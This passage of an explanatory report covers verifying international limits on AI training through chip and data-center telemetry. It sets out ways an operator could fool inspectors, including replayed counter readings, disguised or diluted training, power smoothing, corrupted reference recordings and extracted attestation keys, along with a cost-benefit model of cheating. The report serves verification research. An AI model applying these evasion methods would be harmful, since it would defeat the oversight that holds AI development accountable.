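# How easily a data center operator can fake the power, network and precision readings a foreign inspector relies on

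## What power, network and precision readings reveal about a data center

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in data centers. Because chips are physical objects and use a lot of electricity, several proposals for international rules on AI target the computing rather than the software. These rules need verification, the arms-control term for checking that the parties keep their agreements. One approach to verification uses telemetry, which is measurements of a chip's or a building's activity, such as power, temperature, memory use and network traffic, that do not show the content of the computation. This approach is vulnerable to spoofing, which means making the telemetry indicate the wrong kind or amount of work.

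Suppose two states agree to limit large training runs. Training is computing that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Both states may still do inference, which means running a finished model to produce outputs. An inspector from the other state or an international body arrives at a data center whose operator has declared that the chips do only inference. The inspector is not allowed to see the code, the weights or the data.

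That last condition is hard to negotiate away. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that in some futures where states need such checks, this material will be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. They also list two blunt alternatives that would settle the matter. Inspectors could read all the code, which would expose the secrets, or the operator could cut the power to the chips, which would stop all their useful work. Telemetry is attractive because it might avoid both problems.

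As of early December 2026, no agreement in force provides for inspections of this kind. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In mid-November, their mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents was still not operational (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Days later, the two presidents agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no inspections. A limit on training looks even further off. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that President Trump has shown no interest in pacing AI development and that Beijing has rejected a slowdown.

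Opinions differ on how ready the methods would be if the politics changed. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent". Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that practical arrangements still need research and testing. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more hopeful, concluding that verifying rules on data-center AI could be feasible within a few years, given serious effort.

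### Training and inference, step by step

Training proceeds in iterations, roughly one per second in a large run. In the usual arrangement, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. An iteration starts with the forward pass: each group runs its copy on some text and measures how far the model's predictions are from the text that actually follows. In the backward pass the chips work back through the model and calculate, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient. Each group has seen different data and so has a different gradient, and the groups must exchange and average their gradients before any of them can go on. Last comes the optimiser update, which changes the weights. In its simplest form, with *K* groups, gradients *g*₁ to *g*ₖ and a step size *η*, the update is

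*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* · (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₖ) / *K*

All groups then hold the same new weights, and the next iteration begins.

The forward and backward passes are dense arithmetic and push power up. When the chips then exchange gradients, they mostly wait for the network, and power falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model of this cycle that other researchers built to study the stability of power grids. In that model, the run's power stays high for 55 to 80 per cent of each iteration, then drops by about 30 per cent on average. Because thousands of chips do this in step, the whole building's load rises and falls with them, in a rhythm called the iteration cadence.

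The optimiser update does simple arithmetic on an enormous number of weights, so memory speed limits it and the arithmetic circuits are partly idle. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update appears as a brief, deep dip in a chip's power and makes training stand out more than any other phase does. They recorded one chip at a time, so the exchange between chips did not affect that result. Inference has neither a backward pass nor an optimiser update.

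Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips read the whole prompt at once. Prefill is short and heavy on arithmetic, and it draws more power than the second stage, decode, in which the model generates its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory again, so memory speed limits the speed of decode and the chip draws less power. A serving system handles many requests together, and at every decode step it adds new ones and drops those that have finished. Because the mix of work changes from step to step, Kimpson and colleagues model decode's power as noise spread over a broad band of frequencies, and add prefill bursts at random moments. They had no building-scale recordings of inference, so they chose the amplitudes themselves and deliberately made them large to give the detector a harder test.

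Network traffic also distinguishes training from inference, because training requires groups of chips to exchange far more data. A model with 70 billion weights has a gradient of 70 billion numbers, or 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the groups training it have to combine their versions of the gradient at every iteration. Inference doesn't require this exchange. Scher and Thiergart note that a few dozen to a few hundred well-connected chips can serve a model efficiently, and that only tokens, at a few bytes each, need to pass between one such group and the next.

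The third signal is numerical precision, the number of bits that the chip uses for each number. Training makes very small changes to weights, and coarse formats lose them. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. Developers therefore usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights during training. A finished model's weights no longer change, so operators often run it in 8 or even 4 bits to save memory and time. Precision is a weaker hint than the other two signals because developers can also do much of the arithmetic of training in 8 bits.

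### From a reading to an alarm

A program called a classifier uses these differences to assign a stretch of telemetry to a kind of work, such as training or inference. Its detection rate is the share of training that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted work that it wrongly flags.

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. Suppose an operator secretly trains during 20 of them and does inference during the other 268, and the classifier has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It will flag about 18 of the 20 training windows and about 3 of the 268 inference windows. The inspector gets about 21 alarms and does not know which 3 or so are false. At a site with no training, the same classifier raises about 3 alarms a day.

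Most classifiers compute a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. An inspector who lowers the threshold catches more training but also wrongly flags more innocent work, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

### Where an inspector can take the reading

The chip is both the source of the signal and the nearest place to read it. NVIDIA's processors have built-in counters for power, temperature, clock speed and data transfer, which software reads through a library called NVML. The counters add no overhead and record nothing about the model or the data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that uses only these counters. But the software that reads them runs on the operator's machine, so the operator controls the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*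 (2026) assumes that current chips offer little telemetry an outsider can trust, and that a well-resourced adversary can modify the chips or put a software layer in front of them.

An inspector can also take readings from the cable that feeds the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cable of a single NVIDIA H200 and took ten million samples a second. The inspector can own the probe, and the measurement doesn't rely on the operator's software. But the inspector needs physical access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site. This type of probe also registers only changes in current, not its steady level, so it can't directly measure how much energy the chip has used.

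A meter on a rack or on the building's main supply is far less intrusive. An inspector could clamp one onto an input cable at an existing site. Kimpson and colleagues expect such meters to take around ten samples a second, a million times fewer than the probe. Each meter also measures the combined load of everything behind it. In the study's simulated data center, one main job accounts for 90 per cent of the AI load and eight smaller ones share the rest, on top of a constant overhead. Each reading is an average over a short interval, so a meter that averaged over exactly one second would completely flatten a one-second rhythm. The building meter and the cable probe pick up largely different signals. The probe responds to changes faster than about 34 cycles per second, so it misses the slow iteration rhythm that the meter can follow, but it picks up the fine structure of the optimiser update,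 which the meter misses.

The remaining place to take readings is the network. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes taps, devices vetted by both sides that intercept the data passing between chips. An ambitious tap would record the content of the traffic for a confidential comparison with the declared work, which goes well beyond telemetry. A simpler one would only count how much data crosses a link. The choice of link matters, because the same job can produce quite different traffic inside a server, between servers and at the edge of the building.

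An inspector cannot directly measure from outside the chip which number format, or precision, it uses for its calculations. The inspector would have to read this from the chip's counters or infer it from speed and energy use.

### The judgement of 2024 and the tests of 2026

In a November 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart judged power draw, numerical precision and network activity "likely spoofable" when one country tries to classify the work in another's data center with limited access. As an illustration, they described an operator who makes training look like inference by running it 20 per cent slower, a slowdown that a state could accept. They did not measure this figure. They acknowledged that earlier attempts to classify chip activity from such signals had worked, but they did not expect the same success against a state with a reason to cheat. They thought strict limits on the bandwidth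 between groups of chips would be harder to get around.

They also proposed a repair, in which the operator lets the inspector review the code for a limited time while the chips run the site's most common permitted workloads. The inspector records the telemetry and labels each reading with the work confirmed from the code. A classifier trained on these site-specific recordings then replaces the code review, which the inspector needs again only if the readings drift from the recorded pattern or the operator changes the workloads.

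Labelled data narrows the classifier's task to checking whether current readings resemble the confirmed ones, so the operator has to keep its readings close to that pattern. Without labelled data, the inspector's classifier has to recognise training on chips, software and model designs that may be new to it, run by someone who is trying to disguise the training. Getting the labels requires temporary access to the code, which the state wanted to avoid. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving this access to a neutral party, or to inspectors who live on site and have little contact with home.

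For a year and a half, the "likely spoofable" verdict was based on argument. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still described many of the technologies as not yet built or not yet stress-tested. Systematic measurements against operators who hide training came in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari tested the chip's own counters in June, Gargiulo and Kulp tested the supply cable in September, and Kimpson and colleagues tested a simulated building meter in October.

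### Four ways a reading can mislead

**A forged report** is a reading that does not come from the work it supposedly describes. Gargiulo and Kulp note that software under the operator's control could report counter values without measuring anything, or replay values from an earlier stretch of permitted work while the chips train. A better classifier would not catch this, because the data it receives are a normal record of inference. The remedy is to keep the sensor out of the operator's control. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the same point about AI rules in general, stating that self-reporting does not replace external verification.

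**Reshaped work** produces accurate readings that lead the inspector to a false conclusion. The operator changes the training itself, for example by slowing it down, mixing its steps with other work (dilution), or training only a small set of added weights (LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation). Unlike forgery, this uses up computing capacity. Kimpson and colleagues argue that every distortion of the training schedule reduces the amount of work done, how much the model learns from it, or both. Even a successful disguise can therefore benefit the inspector if it makes the forbidden run inefficient enough.

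**An altered path** changes the signal between the chip and the sensor. Power supplies, distribution equipment and energy storage stand between a chip and a building meter, and each can smooth the current. Kimpson and colleagues consider a delivery network that suppresses one narrow band of frequencies. If training iterations repeat at a frequency within that band, the sign of training disappears from the meter reading, while the rest of the spectrum looks normal and the training continues unaffected. Smoothing is poor evidence of bad faith, because large training runs cause power swings big enough that data center and grid operators already treat them as an engineering problem.

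**A corrupted reference** makes the comparison unreliable even if the later readings are genuine. The reference is the set of recordings of permitted work against which the inspector compares later readings, and the labelled-data repair depends entirely on it. If the chips were running something other than the code under review when the inspector made the recordings, hidden training may later match the pattern and pass. Scher and Thiergart concede that inspectors could find it difficult to be sure they are seeing the true code. They are also unsure how long such a signature stays valid, and an outdated reference can raise alarms against an honest operator.

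## Who controls the chips, the software and the sensors

Not every operator can use all four methods. Someone who rents chips by the hour can't install a battery in front of the building's meter, but a government can. Inspectors' access also varies widely, from reading emailed reports to living on the site.

### A customer, a company and a state

**A customer** rents chips from a cloud provider and tries to pass off training as inference or as non-AI work. In Rahman and Tajdari's description, the customer chooses the programs that run on the chips, while the provider controls the operating system, the hardware and the software layer that divides a machine among customers. The customer therefore can't forge the counter readings or alter the power path. It can still reshape its work, or split it among several providers so that none of them sees a run big enough to report. Detecting a split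 run depends on each provider being able to tell what its own chips are doing.

A company that runs its own chips controls all the software and the schedule, so it can send false reports. Rahman and Tajdari rule this out by assuming protected counters, hardware that stops the operator from switching off or faking the readings. The company also faces non-technical pressures, since its government can search its premises, its staff can talk, and it competes with firms that don't waste their chips. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that mixing training with large amounts of other work makes no economic sense at the scale of the largest models.

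**A state** escapes most of those pressures. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst case, in which a government colludes with all its domestic companies. The cloud provider then has no reason to report a suspicious customer, because the state is in effect the only customer. The state can also divide a large job among sites that each look too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart think sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, and reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own scored attempts, may be even easier to divide because much of it is inference. A state can run any code it likes on the chips. Cankaya points out that an attacker could also build a replica of the inspector's equipment, test its tricks there in secret, and use only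 the ones that work reliably.

A state can also afford to waste computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart consider governments that spend billions of dollars on AI and might spend billions more on defeating verification. The 20 per cent slowdown in their illustration falls within such a budget. In a harsher example, training uses 40 per cent of a chip's capacity on average and inference uses 20 per cent, so an operator who slows training to match inference needs twice the time or twice the chips. They say even that might not deter a state, and they warn against assuming that a state can't do something merely because companies avoid it to save money.

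This is why they set a target for verification of making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long, though they accept that weaker measures can help in combination. The disguises that worked best in the 2026 tests at the supply cable and the building meter multiplied the time or computing needed by less than four, which would hurt a company but is far below the target.

In all three cases, training needs roughly three times as much computing per token as inference, because the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. A state can buy the extra computing but can't avoid needing it. Rahman and Tajdari argue that, because of this, their findings on disguises designed for one kind of operator apply reasonably well to another.

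### What each grade of access closes off

In the table below, each row adds to the access in the row above.

| What the inspector has | Forged report | Reshaped work | Altered path | Corrupted reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote reports only | Open | Open, but hardly needed | Not needed | Open if the reference comes from the same reports |
| Its own meter on the building's supply | Closed if the meter is tamper-evident and covers every feed | Open, at a cost | Open | Open if recorded at the site |
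| Its own probes inside the racks | Closed while the probes are secure | Open, at a cost | Nearly closed | Open if recorded at the site |
| Temporary access to code | As above | Harder: readings must resemble the declared work | As above | Open, and now the main weak point |
| Permanent presence | Closed | Harder, as above | Closed if inspectors can check wiring and storage | Harder: inspectors can witness the recording |

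An inspector with its own meter no longer depends on the operator's reports, but the operator still controls everything behind the meter. Kimpson and colleagues note that their building-meter study did not model an energy store large enough to flatten the load completely. Such a store would discharge while the chips compute and recharge while they communicate. It would not slow training, but the operator would have to buy it, replace it as it wears out and accept some lost energy. The inspector could add a second meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself, because the store has to charge and discharge in the rhythm of the training. If the store is inside the racks, the inspector needs access to the racks.

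Probes leave the operator much less room to fake readings, but they have gaps too. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) reports that a probe clamped to a chip's supply cable missed the current the chip draws through its slot on the circuit board.

The reference recording is still vulnerable to manipulation if the inspector makes it at the site. The operator could not tamper with a recording made on the inspector's own chips, but such a recording may match the foreign site poorly. Temporary code access makes on-site recordings easier to trust, but it also lets the operator know exactly when manipulation would be most effective. Kimpson found that training carried out during the recording can leave the later monitor unable to detect training, without triggering any alarms on permitted work.

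Keeping inspectors on site permanently mainly protects the equipment. Cankaya's list of things to watch continuously includes everyone who enters or leaves, the devices they handle, the cabling of the inspector's sensors, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would also make random checks of seals and of the simpler electronic parts. But they cannot see what a program is doing by standing next to the machine. Even after an inspection, Cankaya would still distrust any processor that the side relying on it had not made itself.

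None of these grades rules out reshaped work, so the inspector has to rely on how much the disguise burdens the operator and on the chance of detecting it.

### What the 2026 studies assume

The published detection rates come from studies with very different assumptions. Another of these studies, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), calculates how much hidden computing could fit within a site's measured energy use.

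| Study | Who owns the sensor | Does the operator know the detector and adapt? | May it alter the power path? | Is the declaration trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari: chip counters | The operator, with protected counters assumed | Yes; it sees the classifier's inner workings in the last of five rounds | No | No declaration used |
| Gargiulo and Kulp: supply cable | The inspector | It tries four fixed disguises | No | No declaration used |
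| Kimpson and colleagues: building meter | The inspector | It knows the detector, its threshold and the meter; eight disguises, one at a time | Yes, short of flattening the load | No |
| Kimpson: declared work at the supply cable | The inspector | No | No | No, but the main test uses honest recordings |
| Kimpson and colleagues: total energy | The inspector | The calculation assumes the worst case | No; the meter shows the true draw | Yes; the declared work really ran |

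In Rahman and Tajdari's study, the operator knows a lot about the classifier but can't alter the readings. In the two supply-cable studies, the inspector doesn't have to trust the operator's counters, but the operator doesn't adapt its disguises to the detector. A high detection rate in one row therefore can't make up for a weakness in another.

An operator who knows how the detector works is much harder to catch. In Rahman and Tajdari's last round, the simulated operator had access to the classifier and escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time, until they retrained the classifier on the new tactics. They call this a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer infiltrating the inspecting agency and stealing the classifier. The building-meter study treats the same knowledge as normal, which seems the better assumption for an agreement between rival states. Baker and colleagues expect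 both sides to vet devices such as network taps, and vetting gives a state a good opportunity to study them. An inspector might still keep a threshold secret, but it would be unwise to depend on that.

Trust in the declaration matters most in the energy study. If the operator declares work that it never ran, it can use the energy set aside for that work on something else. A power meter can't detect this, so the inspector needs a separate check, such as running the declared work again on hardware the inspector trusts (re-execution).

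None of these studies tests an operator who adapts to the detector, alters the power path and corrupts the reference all at once. The building-meter study comes closest, but its power readings are simulated and its operator uses one disguise at a time.

### When cheating pays

A state that signs an agreement and then breaks it presumably wants to keep that secret. Cankaya uses a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for this kind of adversary: cheating is deterred when the chance of detection times the cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain. With the cost of computing added, and assuming that a detected run brings no benefit, the operator's expected result is

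(1 − *p*) · *G* − *p* · *L* − *C*

where *p* is the chance of detection before the run ends, *G* the value of the finished model, *L* the penalty and *C* the cost of the computing.

Suppose, using invented values, that an undisguised run costs 1 unit, the model is worth 10 and the penalty is 20. The disguise that best evaded the building meter needed 93 per cent more computing in a small-scale test, so the cost of a disguised run, *C*, is 1.93. The expected result is then 8.07 − 30*p*, where *p* is the chance of detection, and cheating pays as long as *p* is below about 27 per cent.

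The extra computing hardly affects this result. A disguise that needed only 20 per cent more computing would save the operator 0.73 units, worth as much to it as a 2.4-percentage-point reduction in the chance of detection. When the model is worth many times what it costs to train, the operator will accept a lot of wasted computing for a slightly lower chance of detection.

Time matters far more, at least if each day brings a fresh chance of detection. If that chance is 1 per cent, an operator who needs secrecy for a single day can expect to gain 7.8 units. (A one-day job would normally be smaller and worth less, but keeping the other values fixed isolates the effect of time.) An operator who needs secrecy for more than 31 days can expect a loss. With the disguise, a run that would otherwise take 90 days takes 174 days on the same chips. The chance of detection is then 1 − 0.99¹⁷⁴, or about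 83 per cent, and the expected loss is 16.7 units.

But the days may not be independent. In the building-meter simulations, the inspector's test caught 44 per cent of the runs with this disguise within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. Waiting longer would have helped very little, because the test would never have raised an alarm for nearly all of the remaining runs. The operator in this example would therefore probably be caught within a day, and continuing for months would add little to the risk. However, the 87 per cent is an average over runs with randomly chosen rhythms. An operator who had rehearsed on a replica might know in advance that the test would miss its run. Its chance of detection by that meter would then be close to zero, whether the run lasted a day or months. An inspector worried about long runs should therefore consider lasting blind spots as well as the daily detection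 rate, and adding a second type of sensor may help more than another month with the first.

The penalty is also less certain than the formula suggests. Cankaya notes that a mismatch in the data doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a random hardware error or a fault in the inspector's software. If the operator can explain away three detections out of four, the 83 per cent chance in the 174-day example falls to 21 per cent, and the operator again stands to gain from cheating.

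A large enough gain from cheating has the same effect. If a government values the model at 100 units and expects a penalty of only 10, cheating has a positive expected value even with an 87 per cent chance of detection. Scher and Thiergart expect that the benefits of breaking such an agreement could look very large to a state, and sensors cannot reduce those benefits.

### Chips at other sites

Telemetry from a known data center doesn't cover chips anywhere else. Baker and colleagues therefore treat accounting for known data centers and ruling out hidden ones as separate tasks. The two affect each other, because good sensors at declared sites make undeclared chips more attractive. An operator doesn't have to disguise what hidden chips are doing, so it avoids the extra computing that disguise requires, and *p* becomes the chance that an intelligence agency or a whistleblower finds the chips.

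Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data center, count them there and watch them with cameras. Older chips are harder to trace. Millions were already in use in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of their locations. They suggest that searches might find secret sites with more than about 50,000 chips, but a state could spread its training run over several smaller sites.

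## Forged and replayed readings from the chip's own counters

Readings from the chip's own counters are the easiest to forge, because they pass through several layers of the operator's software.

### The path of a reading

To find out how much power a chip is drawing, a monitoring program on the same machine requests a reading from NVML, NVIDIA's software library. NVML passes the request to the driver, the part of the operating system that communicates with the chip, and the driver passes it to the firmware, the built-in software that manages the chip. In recent NVIDIA chips, much of this firmware runs on a small control processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) found that this processor communicates only with the driver. The reading comes back the same way, and the monitoring program sends it to the inspector over the network.

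Data-center chips can also sign a statement of which firmware they are running, a process called attestation. Attestation covers only the start of a reading's path from the chip to the inspector.

| Stage | Who controls it | Does the chip's attestation cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware on the chip | NVIDIA, unless the operator attacks the hardware | Yes |
| Driver | The operator | No |
| NVML library | The operator | No |
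| Monitoring program | The operator, even if the inspector wrote it | No |
| Network connection | The operator | No |

NVIDIA has offered a similar commercial service, Fleet Intelligence, since May 2026 (Converge Digest, 2026). A program on the operator's machine sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud, including clock speeds, memory use and errors, according to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*. NVIDIA describes the service as optional, and its customers have no reason to falsify the readings because they want to know the state of their own chips.

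### Why a better classifier does not help

NVML, NVIDIA's monitoring library, returns a plain number, such as 412 watts, without proof that a sensor measured it. Anyone who controls the driver or the library can therefore substitute an invented or replayed value, which takes almost no computation.

Invented readings may contain mistakes, such as power that rises for an hour while the temperature stays flat. A replay of real inference has no such mistakes. The classifier's decision depends only on the readings it receives, so if the replayed readings are a fair sample of permitted work,

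P(alarm, given a replay) = P(alarm, given permitted work)

The detection rate then equals the false-alarm rate. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which was about 98 per cent accurate on honest readings, wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the work that was not training. It would also flag about 3 per cent of replayed readings, so the inspector would see the same number of alarms as at an honest site. The inspector could store old readings and search for exact copies, but this would not catch live readings from a different chip that really is doing inference.

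To detect a replay, the inspector needs information that did not come through the operator's software. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop chip's reported power with a smart plug's measurements for 49 workloads, though only to check accuracy. At a data center, the inspector could make the same comparison using their own power meters.

### What would protect the readings

Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the hardware provides three protections.

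A tamper-resistant read path would stop the operator from inventing values. The monitoring program would take its readings from a source that the operator's software can't alter, such as a protected area at the boundary of the chip's firmware. Current chips have part of what this needs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a key fused into each chip and a start-up check, called secure boot, that lets the chip run only firmware signed by NVIDIA. Once loaded, the firmware can't change until the next reset.

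The driver has no such protection. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that the attestation check still passed after they loaded a modified driver. Someone replied that the check covers firmware the driver loads onto the chip, but not the driver itself.

Signed readings would stop substitution and replay. The inspector sends a fresh random number *r*, called a nonce, and the chip uses its private key *k* to compute a signature over the reading and the nonce together:

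*s* = Sign(*k*; reading, *r*)

The inspector checks *s* with the matching public key. If anyone has altered the reading, the signature no longer matches it. A replayed message contains an old nonce, and a message from another chip is signed with the wrong key. This last check requires a reliable list of which key belongs to which chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated that such chip identities were one to three years away, and they warned that basic serial numbers are not secure against a cheating operator.

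NVIDIA's attestation already works this way, including the nonce, but it doesn't sign power, temperature or memory readings. According to Gu and colleagues, the report contains 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a piece of firmware or a setting, which the verifier compares with a list of expected values. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists results that include the firmware and driver versions and whether the hashes and nonce match. In Fleet Intelligence, readings flow continuously from the operator's machine, but NVIDIA describes signed evidence only for the chip's integrity, which is checked daily or on demand. The service doesn't offer that check for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

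Where the signing happens also matters, because if the operator's driver could hand a false value to the signing unit, the false reading would carry a valid signature. Signing therefore adds little unless the read path is protected too.

Verifying the monitoring program at start-up would stop the operator from swapping in a classifier that labels everything as inference. Rahman and Tajdari want this check to cover the program, the classifier's weights and the code that prepares the readings. The check matters mainly when the classifier runs on the operator's machine. An inspector who received signed readings could run the classifier in their own country, although the operator might object to sending second-by-second readings from its chips abroad.

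The nearest existing technology is confidential computing. A server's main processor runs a virtual machine, a self-contained software computer, in encrypted memory that the server's owner can't read. The processor also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. Recent NVIDIA chips can be part of this protected environment. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considered the technology's central limitation to be that it didn't support work across several chips. However, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects several Blackwell chips and the links between them.

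In principle, one protected virtual machine could hold the driver, NVML and the monitoring program. But confidential computing is meant for a customer who distrusts the server's owner, and it gives that customer full control inside the virtual machine. In an inspection, the code inside would belong to the operator, who is the one under suspicion. Both sides would have to agree on a software package that runs the operator's code without letting it alter the driver or the monitor. Confidential computing is also meant to hide work from outsiders, so in this mode the chip disables its detailed performance counters, which could leak a customer's secrets.

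### When a state holds the hardware

A state that owns the data center can also open the servers, which threatens signatures more than secure boot. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains that secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite. Attestation needs a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts that key can forge attestations.

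In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University obtained attestation keys from fully updated machines by physically intercepting the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They could then run work on NVIDIA chips outside the protected environment and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. Intel (2025) responded that its protections still do not cover physical attacks of this type. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's security model similarly excludes attacks that open the chip's package, which are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Newer proposals have the same gaps. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving properties of AI models, assumes that the NVIDIA chip is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks.

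Ansari expects companies to attack mostly software, which existing techniques can in principle deal with. States have laboratories that can open and edit chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible that they would do this to thousands of chips one by one. Ansari worries more about a backdoor added during design or manufacturing, which would affect a whole production run. Ansari recommends tamper-evident hardware, where an attack leaves traces for inspectors to find, and compares this to nuclear safeguards. Current counters do badly by this standard. Ansari rates them the weakest basis for measuring computing against a determined adversary, because their designers intended them for debugging.

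The argument about scale is convincing for attacks that need a laboratory for every chip, but less so for the 2025 attack, which targeted the server instead of the AI chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared et al.) describes that attack as low-cost. A state might be able to repeat it on many servers. Detecting the tampering would then depend on inspectors regularly looking inside the servers, or on cameras they can trust. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes linking attestation to tamper-evident cameras and access controls, but describes today's technologies as a patchwork that still needs research and common standards.

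A more ambitious design puts the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor that checks how the chip is used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that such devices would have to withstand tampering even by states and be fully open source so that every party could audit them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that tamper-proof chips are one to five years away. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware to meter a chip's computing would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. An agreement signed in the next few years would therefore mostly cover chips without these protections.

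The inspector also has to trust the manufacturer, because NVIDIA issues the certificate at the root of its attestation and publishes the list of expected values. Gu and colleagues had to piece together how the system works from patents, driver code and experiments. When they switched on confidential mode and read about 4.2 million register locations on an H100, 1,042 still returned values, and no public documentation explains what most of these registers do. A Chinese inspector in the United States would have good reason not to accept NVIDIA's assurances, though an American inspector in China might.

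### Timed puzzles in place of counters

Monfared and colleagues look for signals that remain useful when neither the host machine nor the chip is trustworthy. The inspector's computer sends the chip a puzzle containing a fresh random number, checks the answer and measures how long it took. Because the number is random, the chip can't prepare the answer in advance. If other work is using the circuits or memory the puzzle needs, the answer arrives late. The researchers tested four kinds of puzzle.

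In a proof-of-work puzzle, the chip searches for an input whose hash falls below a target. It can find one only by trial and error, so if each try succeeds with probability *p*, the search takes 1/*p* tries on average. Solving times vary by chance, with a standard deviation as large as their mean, so the inspector needs about 100 answers to estimate the mean to within roughly 10 per cent.

Matrix puzzles make the chip multiply large random matrices, with 32,768 rows and columns in the tests. This occupies the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. Delay puzzles make the chip's general-purpose cores compute long chains of squarings. Each squaring depends on the previous result, so extra cores can't speed up a chain, and solving times vary much less than in proof of work.

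The memory puzzle works differently. The inspector first fills a large part of the chip's memory with random data, then at unpredictable moments asks for a hash that depends on both the data and a new random number. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. The extra delay is roughly

Δ*T* ≈ *S* / *B*

where *S* is the amount of data to fetch and *B* is the speed of the connection.

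The experiments used two NVIDIA chips, the small T4 and the H100. On the T4, a language model using about 2 gigabytes of memory slowed the proof-of-work answers moderately, and one using about 9 gigabytes slowed them more. On the H100, moving 60 gigabytes of random data off the chip delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. A 72-billion-parameter model was too big for the chip's memory and pushed some of the data out, which visibly slowed the answers.

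These checks would also burden honest operators. The three computing puzzles used extra power and memory and noticeably slowed the permitted work. The memory puzzle hardly affected power or speed, but it would take up 60 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on a standard H100, and many operators need that space to serve their models.

A late answer shows only that the chip is busy, which is the bigger problem for a limit on training. The competing programs in the experiments were language models doing inference, and chips at a site that has declared inference should be busy anyway. Monfared and colleagues set no alarm thresholds and report no detection or false-alarm rates. They call their measurements heuristic indicators rather than proofs.

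An operator could also use spare chips to cheat, because the method tries to rule out answers from a different model of chip but accepts answers from another chip of the same model. A state could keep some chips out of the training run and use them to answer for the others. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying individual chips by small timing differences in their memory systems, without relying on the manufacturer's keys. If that worked against a state, timed puzzles would be most useful for chips that an agreement requires to stand idle, because any heavy use of those chips would be a violation.

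## Disguised training measured at a single chip

An operator who can't falsify the readings can still change what the chips do. Two experiments in 2026 measured how well this works against an inspector who watches one chip at a time. One took readings from the chip's own counters, and the other used a probe on its power supply cable.

### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari recorded how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between the chip and the rest of the machine. They took these nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours, on nine NVIDIA chip models from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, and 421 of those were disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included physics simulations, cryptocurrency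 mining, video processing and idle chips.

Their classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a stretch of readings, such as whether the power varies by more than a certain amount, and its result counts as one vote towards the classification. The tests use 166 numbers that summarise each stretch, including averages, spreads and measures of how regularly a signal repeats.

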